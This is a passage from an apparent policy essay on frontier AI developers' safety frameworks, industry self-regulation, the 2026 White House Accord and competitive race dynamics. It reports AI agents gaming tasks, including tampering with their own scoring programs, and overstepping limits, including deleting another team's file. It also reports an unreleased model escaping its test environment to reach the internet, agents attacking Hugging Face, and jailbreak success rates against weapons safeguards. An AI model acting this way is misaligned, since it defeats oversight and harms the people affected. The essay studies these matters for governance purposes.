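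Outside criticism seems to have had some effect. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to change the public version in response. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some scrutiny by joining Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

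### How differently do the models behave?

Developers with similar policies still produce models that behave very differently. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For example, an agent might tamper with the program that scores its work instead of solving the problem. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes another case, in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

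Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. The figures below for the Anthropic models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
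| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All four of these developers have safety frameworks, so having one does not ensure similar results. But the test measures models, not their developers' motives. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, and the company's values presumably did not vary that much from one model to the next. Training methods, model size and release date could all affect the results.

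Customers also want agents that do the job properly, so a developer has a commercial reason to reduce cheating even if it doesn't care about safety. Cheating doesn't imply that a model means to deceive anyone, and AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses the word without assuming so.

Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons measure something closer to the commitments in the frameworks. Single attempts to get round the chemical weapons safeguards succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent. Here too, a developer could score better through greater skill or more money as easily as through stronger conviction about safety.

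### Is revision a sign of learning?

Much of this has an innocent explanation. The first frameworks set rules for dangers nobody had yet seen, so some of the rules were bound to be bad. A company that finds a bad rule should change it. Anthropic, for instance, once timed its full assessments partly by fourfold increases in effective computing power, a measure of the resources behind a model. It replaced this with a risk report every three to six months, which may well be a better way to keep up with models that improve continuously.

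Some revisions also made frameworks stricter. When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, it strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. In 2026, Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones. California's law had come into force by then, so Meta may have been responding to legal pressure as well as learning from experience.

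Learning is a less convincing explanation when a company removes a rule and puts nothing equally firm in its place. A company that has learnt that a numerical threshold was poorly designed should be able to propose a better number or another clear test. In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general statement that it would decide whether each risk was acceptable, which gave it more discretion and left outsiders with less to check.

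The clauses about rivals are also hard to explain as better drafting. They allow a company to accept more risk because of what a competitor has done, even if its own model is as dangerous as before. The companies may have learned that others would not follow their example, but a company that gives up a norm for that reason had been keeping it partly in the hope that others would join in.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to test the two explanations. If companies are learning, they should revise their frameworks after new findings about safety, such as a failed safeguard or an unexpected ability. If competition is eroding their standards, the revisions should follow rivals' releases. Zhu has already collected the versions and coded the changes, so researchers could place each weakening on a timeline beside safety incidents and competitors' launches. They would need to include companies'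 private deadlines, because a developer may relax a rule to make way for an unannounced model.

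## Could an industry body socialise AI developers as international organisations socialise states?

Each developer writes and revises its safety framework alone. An industry body could bring the people who do this work into regular contact, as COREPER does for the ambassadors of EU member states. Several bodies and agreements already connect frontier developers, but none combines frequent contact with serious inspection and penalties strong enough to deter a company.

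### How developers differ from states

Only twelve companies have published an AI safety framework, compared with almost two hundred states in the United Nations. A group of twelve is small enough that every member can know who broke a promise, as is the case among the nuclear utilities.

Staff at rival developers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and many studied machine learning in the same university departments, so DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure should be strong. But machine learning has no agreed code on when to refuse to build something, and no licensing body that can strike off a researcher as a medical council can strike off a doctor. Shared training probably spreads technical methods more reliably than it spreads duties.

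AI researchers often move to a competitor, whereas diplomats do not normally leave to represent another country. California, where several of the largest developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid such moves. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned, complaining that safety had come second to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. Moves like this carry ideas between companies, but they also sort researchers by their views. If the most worried researchers gather at one developer, its safety norms grow stronger, while those of the company they left may weaken. As with Hooghe's Commission officials, an observer could easily mistake this sorting for socialisation.

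Time is a greater obstacle, because socialisation among states seems to take many years, and Anthropic's promise to pause training unilaterally lasted less than two and a half years.

Developers can also fail, change business or be bought. xAI, founded in 2023, is already part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Two of the eight Seoul signatories that never published a full framework had largely stopped developing frontier models. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff two months before the summit, and 01.AI gave up training the largest models in early 2025. Their failure to publish is therefore weaker evidence against the norm than it looks. Such turnover also makes socialisation harder for any industry body, which may spend years persuading people at a company that then becomes unimportant.

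An industry body would also have to work out whom to persuade. An ambassador who changes his mind has to convince a minister, who answers to a cabinet and a parliament. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so convincing him might be enough, but he could also overrule every safety specialist the company sends to meetings. Even formal power over a chief executive may give little control in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

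A developer can leave a voluntary body at once, whereas the states that left the landmine treaty had to give six months' notice. A developer cannot so easily escape its government, however. American courts and regulators have authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, while no one has comparable authority over states. But no common authority governs those two companies and DeepSeek, so Waltz's account of states that must look after themselves still describes part of the industry.

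These differences suggest that a safety norm would spread faster among developers than among states but would be less likely to last.

### Contact without much inspection

| Body or agreement | Members | Contact | Inspection | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Joint technical work and voluntary exchange of information | None announced | None announced |
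| Exchange of safety tests, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | One round of testing | Each tested the other's released models | Bad publicity at most |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Joint research and tests | Institutes test models, usually with the developer's consent | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Meetings with a government task force | An auditor hired by each company | None |

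The Frontier Model Forum is AI developers' closest equivalent to the chemical industry's association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Specialists from competing companies can discuss shared problems there in private, which fits several of the conditions that favour persuasion. But the forum covers a much narrower range of subjects than COREPER, so a member that gives way on one has less chance of a favour in return on another.

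In its report on how members design their frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum finds that they agree on which dangers to include. Every member covers at least two of three: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously in dangerous ways. They agree less on how to measure acceptable risk. A company can compare its new model with a fixed level of risk, or ask how much danger the model adds to what other models already make possible. The forum observes that a fixed level could hold a developer back if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while measuring only the added danger may let risk rise gradually, which it calls "risk creep". It leaves the question open and suggests that common industry practices may help.

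This is the problem behind OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, and the forum's members include several of the companies that would have to solve it. If they agreed on a fixed level and kept to it, that would be better evidence of peer influence than more joint reports. So far the forum has mainly described what its members do. A newcomer can learn the role of a frontier developer from those descriptions, which is Checkel's Type I socialisation, but they don't give any company much reason to do more than the others.

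#### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as requests about drugs and weapons, though OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own models declined less often and made more mistakes.

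As in the nuclear industry, people who knew the technology examined a peer's work, and Anthropic and OpenAI each let a competitor publish its weaknesses. But the exchange covered models that were already on sale, so neither company could use it to stop a release. Their cooperation was also limited to safety. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of use. The exchange shows that rivals can evaluate each other's models, but a single exchange is far too little contact to change what either company wants.

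#### Government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, is closer to an ordinary international organisation because its members are governments. Institutes from several countries have tested models together and compared their methods. Any socialisation through this work would affect officials first. They might come to agree on what makes a good test and then expect developers to meet that standard.

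Some institutes also have direct contact with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major models before and after release. Staff also move from companies to institutes. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, became the American institute's head of AI safety that year. But the institute could not forbid a release, and a norm that spreads through governments is vulnerable to political change. In 2025 both Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

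### A self-regulator modelled on finance

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra). Finra is the private, non-profit organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, and it has powers that no AI body has today.

A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public must generally belong to Finra. Finra inspects its more than 3,000 member firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm loses most of its business. The government's Securities and Exchange Commission approves Finra's rules and can review its penalties. This is conditionality with the right to trade as the reward, so firms can be expected to comply whether or not their brokers believe in the rules, though brokers who spend a career under them may come to think them proper.

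An AI version of Finra would have the penalties that Responsible Care lacked, but it would need a law requiring developers to join. Otherwise, it would be another voluntary body, and developers that disliked the rules could stay out. The small number of developers also makes expulsion harder. Finra loses little in fees when it expels one broker out of thousands, while an AI body with eight members might depend on the company it needed to punish.

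Finra's record is mixed. A 2009 review found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover a large fraud by the financier Allen Stanford, despite warnings from several sources. The power to punish helps only if inspectors understand what they are inspecting, and many of the people who best understand AI work for the companies that would be inspected.

Talks followed Hassabis's proposal, but when six companies reached an agreement that September, it contained no common inspectorate of this kind.

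### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The agreement is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the name Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

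Each company promised internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and staff with enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. An external auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee will then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to.

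The accord originally contained no dates. The companies agreed them with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor, and announced a plan and timetable for technical controls |
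| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aimed to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to them |

The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses the word "aim", so a company whose committee does not meet in January will not strictly have broken its promise. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by appointing an auditor on 31 December, then wait another year for any findings about its models.

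The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with harmful uses of AI, but as Duball points out, he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that normally pursues companies for deceiving the public. A developer that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls might still be breaking existing consumer law, but one that admitted it had not hired an auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House.

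The content of the audits is just as uncertain. The "minimum internal standards" are internal to each company, so six auditors could approve six different levels of protection. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) describes a wider shift in which AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. Responsible Care's experience with outside certification is discouraging.

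### Peer pressure or the state's shadow?

A voluntary agreement can hold because the government might otherwise impose something worse, an effect political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". The accord could hold for this reason, or because the companies care what the others think of them, and its origins support both explanations.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a competitor, Zuckerberg, who had been thinking about it since a state dinner the week before, where he sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and talked with him. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent round a draft, for which Huang helped to gather support. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Zuckerberg was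 acting as a norm entrepreneur, though a company that expects some form of oversight has good reason to write the first draft itself, and Meta had refused to sign the EU's more detailed Code of Practice a year earlier.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the accord, yet neither company signed. Peer pressure therefore had limits, since a company could decline even in front of the president and its main competitors. This does not show that the two companies reject the accord's aims, because both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have safety frameworks. The accord also gives signatories no way to judge one another afterwards. Each auditor's report goes to the company's own board, and the accord has no equivalent of the nuclear institute's annual meeting.

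Government has had a more visible effect on the details. The accord had no timetable for two months, then got one when the companies met the task force. The task force's chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, has experience supervising a self-regulator because he previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission.

But the threat of federal intervention is weak. The nuclear regulator could close a plant, while no one at the White House has threatened to close an AI developer. On the day of the signing, Trump said that he would never stifle the technology's growth, and he continues to oppose federal AI legislation. The accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

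Other authorities pose a more credible threat. A company that hires an auditor now gets some practice for the audits that Illinois will require. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a company has reasons to want an auditor's report whatever its competitors think. Its compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the accord works, because it might have hired an auditor anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the same argument about treaties.

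On present evidence, the accord depends more on public reputation and legal risk than on peer pressure, and resembles Responsible Care more than the nuclear institute. But it starts with outside auditors and a very small membership, two advantages that Responsible Care lacked. A sign of peer pressure would be a signatory publicly criticising another for missing a deadline, or Microsoft and Amazon adopting the same controls without signing.

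Commentators who accept the accord as a beginning disagree about what should follow. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step that leaves questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary measures as permanent could lead to a decade of commitments without enforceable accountability. The history of other industries mostly supports the last two views.

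### Agreeing in advance what to do after a failure

The accord and the frameworks are mainly meant to prevent accidents. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers have given much less thought to how they would act together if prevention failed. Suppose a model copies itself onto outside computers but cannot improve itself further, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Cloud providers might need to search their machines, other developers might need to check for the same fault, and a government might need to warn hospitals or banks. Existing frameworks have no explicit triggers or procedures for such a case, so these organisations might first discuss it during the emergency.

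Mengesha explains the gap as a problem of incentives. A company that keeps staff on standby or commits to slowing down bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate change, players can avoid a disaster by contributing enough money to a common fund. When they do not know how much is enough, cooperation collapses even among people who want it to succeed, because each becomes less confident that the others will contribute. Developers likewise disagree about where the dangerous threshold lies and cannot tell how the others would respond.

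The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios for possible emergencies, and a public authority would ask developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies to file response plans in a standard form. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans, run exercises and update the scenarios. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if a declared trigger occurred and they failed to act.

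Nuclear safety and public health offer partial models. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so countries can understand each other's warnings without first negotiating terms. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

Organisations would have to file the reasoning behind their plans as well as the triggers, which could help socialise developers. COREPER's ambassadors learnt which of their colleagues' difficulties were real by hearing them explained, and developers might learn similarly from each other's filed reasoning. Other developers could also quote a filed plan back at a company that did nothing, as in the spiral model.

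The argument is conceptual, and nobody has tried the registry. Mengesha thinks transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially, yet the design relies on bonds, audits and public contracts to discourage empty promises. Mengesha also reads today's frameworks generously, as containing firm commitments to halt or withhold a model, whereas Stelling and colleagues found mostly vague ones. Other participants would learn very little from such vague plans about what a company would do.

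### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which could cover much of what a strict safety body might want its members to do. Developers run little risk when they share a newly discovered way round a safeguard or agree on how to test for one. The risk is much higher if they agree to delay their models, limit their computing power or stop doing business with a company that ignores the rules. In ordinary markets, cartels use agreements of this kind to raise prices.

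An industry body can break antitrust law even if it is sincerely concerned about safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, reasoning that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and that any exceptions are for Congress to make.

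Regulators have reason to be suspicious of technical cooperation between companies, since companies have used it to avoid improving their products. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology. It fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total, and Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Engineers from the rival companies had met regularly and developed a shared norm of doing less than they could.

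A July 2026 bill would give AI developers an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent, as it protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats. An exemption would matter most for joint limits on development, which became a practical question with the calls for a slowdown in 2026. It would also stop companies that do not want to cooperate from using antitrust law as an excuse. Outsiders cannot easily tell now whether a company's legal worry is genuine.

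The scope of any exemption matters because one that covered anything companies called safety could have protected the diesel agreement. A narrower exemption might require companies to notify the government, publish what they agreed and seek renewal after a few years. The White House Accord largely avoids the issue, because each company promises to supervise its own models and doesn't promise its competitors that it will sell less.

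### Would a safety body protect the companies that run it?

Critics say that the largest developers support safety rules because the rules keep newcomers out. Audits, secure computing and a team of safety specialists cost a large company a small part of its budget, but they could be a serious burden for a start-up or a university group that releases its models freely. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to capture regulation of the industry, but three years later Meta's chief executive drafted the accord.

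Standards bodies have served incumbents before. In 1980 the association that publishes America's main electrical code was about to approve plastic pipes for protecting wires in buildings. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The official reason for caution was fire safety. A plastic pipe manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel pipe makers' actions were not immune from antitrust law.

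The usual reply is that rules can exempt small developers. California's fullest duties, for example, apply only to the largest developers, so a start-up can grow for some time before it has to meet them. The White House Accord places no duties on companies that haven't signed it. Supporters of common standards can also point out that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it, and that a company that can afford the computing power for a frontier model can usually afford an audit. These are good answers to the claim that today's rules shut newcomers out, but voluntary standards can become harder to avoid if customers, insurers or courts start to treat them as the minimum.

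They do not address a related worry, that incumbents will set standards low enough to suit themselves and then use them to resist stricter laws. Oil drilling standards were set at the lowest common denominator and the chemical industry's code was undemanding, which makes this at least as likely as exclusion. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses that AI companies' decisions must serve the public interest, which an industry body has no automatic reason to ensure. Finra partly guards against the problem by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry and submitting its rules to the government for approval. Under the White House Accord, each company writes its own internal standards, pays its own auditor and sends the results to its own directors.

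## How does competition change the spread of a safety norm?

A safety norm that slows a developer down helps its rivals, especially if they do not follow it. Competition should therefore matter little when a norm requires companies to publish a document, and a great deal when it requires them to delay a model. Autumn 2026 provided a rough test, when the heads of several rival developers publicly agreed that AI development should slow down and each then had to decide what to do about it.

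### When cutting safety pays

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work takes time, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which every team values at zero.

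In the model, enmity is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy to see a rival succeed as to succeed itself, while at 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety work becomes slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The teams stop cutting when these two effects balance, at a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and µ is the range over which skill varies. A high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

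With two teams, full enmity and µ at 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent, but halving the enmity among them lowers it to 60 per cent.

The race is more dangerous if the teams know one another's skill. The leader then only has to stay ahead of the team in second place, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes hardly any precautions. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

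An industry body could help in such a race by reducing enmity, since a developer that trusts its rivals has less to fear from losing to them. But it could do harm if members learned at its meetings how close the race was.

The model assumes a single finishing line and leaves out customers, courts and repeated dealings. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, instead consider a race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They acknowledge that being first may not be an advantage, because a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where it is at least a moderate advantage, they expect a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer all of them to invest properly in safety, yet each expects to gain by investing less.

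In their analysis, a company weighs what it would get from being careful or careless, given how likely its rival is to be careful. Cooperation is easier when companies trust one another to be careful, gain more if everyone is careful, and lose more if everyone is careless. It is also easier when a company would lose little by being careful alone and gain little by being careless alone. Repeated dealings help too, because a company that cheats now can expect retaliation later.

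Askell and colleagues want companies to be open about their intentions and conduct, since this builds trust. Such openness need not conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' result, which concerns information about rivals' progress. A developer that learns its rival tests models thoroughly can do the same with less risk of losing ground, but learning that the rival is two weeks behind gives it a reason to hurry. A detailed safety report on an unreleased model, though, is likely to reveal both the developer's testing and its progress.

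### A worked example

Neither analysis treats peer approval and conviction as separate quantities, although socialisation is supposed to work through them. The following example does. Its numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters. A developer adopts a norm if

b + i + s·x ≥ c + k(1−x) + t·x

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Share of the developer's rivals that have adopted the norm |
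| b | Private benefit, such as fewer accidents |
| i | Conviction that the norm is right |
| s | Peer approval when every rival has adopted |
| c | Direct cost, such as staff time |
| k | Loss to rivals when none of them has adopted |
| t | Gain from breaking ranks when all of them are holding back |

Take six developers, so that each has five rivals, and let b = 1, s = 6 and c = 3.

| Case | Threshold | Rivals that must adopt first |
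|---|---|---|
| No competition and no conviction (i = k = t = 0) | 1/3 | Two |
| Rivals without the norm take business (k = 6) | 2/3 | Four |
| Breaking ranks also pays (k = 6, t = 5) | 8/7 | Impossible |
| Developers have some conviction (k = 6, t = 5, i = 2) | 6/7 | All five |

In the first case, a developer adopts once 1 + 6x reaches 3, which takes the approval of at least two rivals. This threshold matches Finnemore and Sikkink's one third only because of the numbers chosen, so it is no evidence for their hypothesis. Someone also has to go first, which is the role of norm entrepreneurs, and a developer with a conviction of 2 would do so.

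The second case adds the business a developer loses to less careful rivals. The norm can still reach a tipping point, but only after four of the five developers have adopted it, and a developer adopting it alone would now need a conviction of 8. Each new adopter helps the norm spread by adding its approval and leaving one fewer careless competitor.

The gain from ignoring the norm, by contrast, grows as more developers adopt it. When all five rivals are holding back, a developer in the third case gains 7 in benefit and approval by joining them. But it also loses 3 directly and gives up the gain of 5 from ignoring the norm, a total of 8, so it does better by not joining. Even if all six adopted the norm together, each would then have a reason to drop it.

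A conviction of 2 is enough to change this, since the developer then has 9 in favour of following the norm and 8 against. But the norm is fragile, because if a single rival refuses, the balance becomes 7.8 against 8.2 and the others leave too. Nobody would go first, as a developer acting alone would still need a conviction of 8. Six developers could therefore keep racing while each sincerely says it would slow down if the others did. They need a way to start together, such as a promise that takes effect only when all have signed. The landmine treaty had a weaker version of this, since it entered into force only after forty ratifications.

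A law that removed the gain from breaking the norm would return t to 0. The threshold would then be two thirds without any conviction, or one half with a conviction of 2. So regulation and conviction can support each other, as they seemed to in the nuclear industry.

Private benefit and conviction have the same effect in the formula. Raising b from 1 to 3 changes the result as much as a conviction of 2 does, so nobody could tell from the developers' conduct which had changed. The example also holds conviction fixed, whereas constructivists expect it to grow with contact. It could also shrink. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if only profit drove them can be self-fulfilling.

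### Which norms does competition obstruct?

The table below sorts some real norms by how much a developer risks by following them. The ratings are judgements, since no one has measured k or t.

| Norm | Loss to rivals without it (k) | Gain from breaking ranks (t) | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework or risk report | Very low | Very low | Twelve developers have frameworks |
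| Letting outside evaluators work inside the company | Low, apart from the risk to trade secrets | Low | Anthropic has begun and OpenAI has promised to |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Moderate, as some harmless requests are refused too | Moderate | Common, but of uneven strength |
| Waiting before using a new model for AI research | Moderate, and higher for a longer wait | High | Anthropic, for 14 days, as an experiment |
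| Delaying the training of a new model | High | High | Single delays by OpenAI and Anthropic |

The norms at the top have spread furthest, as the worked example would predict. But competition may not be the only reason for the difference. Governments had asked for safety frameworks and set a deadline for them, and nobody has done the same for delays in training.

The ratings can also change with circumstances. A delay is less of a sacrifice for a developer that is far ahead of its rivals, and a waiting period matters more when each new model is much better at research than the one before.

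### What happened when rivals agreed to slow down?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI was the first developer to slow down despite competition. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

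On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with three proposals. Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

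*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had already dissented.

Although this looks like a very fast norm cascade, each chief executive may have been reacting to the same recent events rather than to one another. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, points to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Saying that the industry should slow down also commits a company to very little.

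Only OpenAI seems to have matched Anthropic's specific promise. Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate, but Altman thought OpenAI could start work on safety without one (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Altman also accepted that the shift to safety would involve a trade-off (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

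#### Why agreement did not lead to a joint slowdown

ABC News lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as the main obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI put off its sale for the year while it worked on safety. AI companies' shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay.

Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But in a strict prisoner's dilemma, the third case in the worked example, assurance would not help, because each company does better by carrying on even when it is certain that the other will slow down. If assurance would be enough, the developers are in the fourth case, and need to slow down together and check on one another. Their public statements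 fit the fourth case better, but a company in the third case would also have good reason to make them, since it gains if its rivals believe them and slow down.

Agreeing on a method was also difficult. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it expected the company to find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one. The White House Accord of 29 September set no limit on anyone's pace.

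#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the alignment of the model and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision, whereas OpenAI had delayed training in September after a model got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet. (This may be the same pause that Heath described in August.)

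*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also promised that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

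The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates for the delay and the waiting periods, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives its estimate for a cap on research.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
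| Waiting 14 days with every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with every new model | The same milestone arrives about 2 months later |
| Limiting research on capabilities to 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI arrives about a year later |

The figures for the delay and the waiting periods are medians, and Lifland thinks the figure for the delay is slightly too low. The six-week delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their result is not independent support, since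 any mistake in the group's model would affect both sets of estimates.

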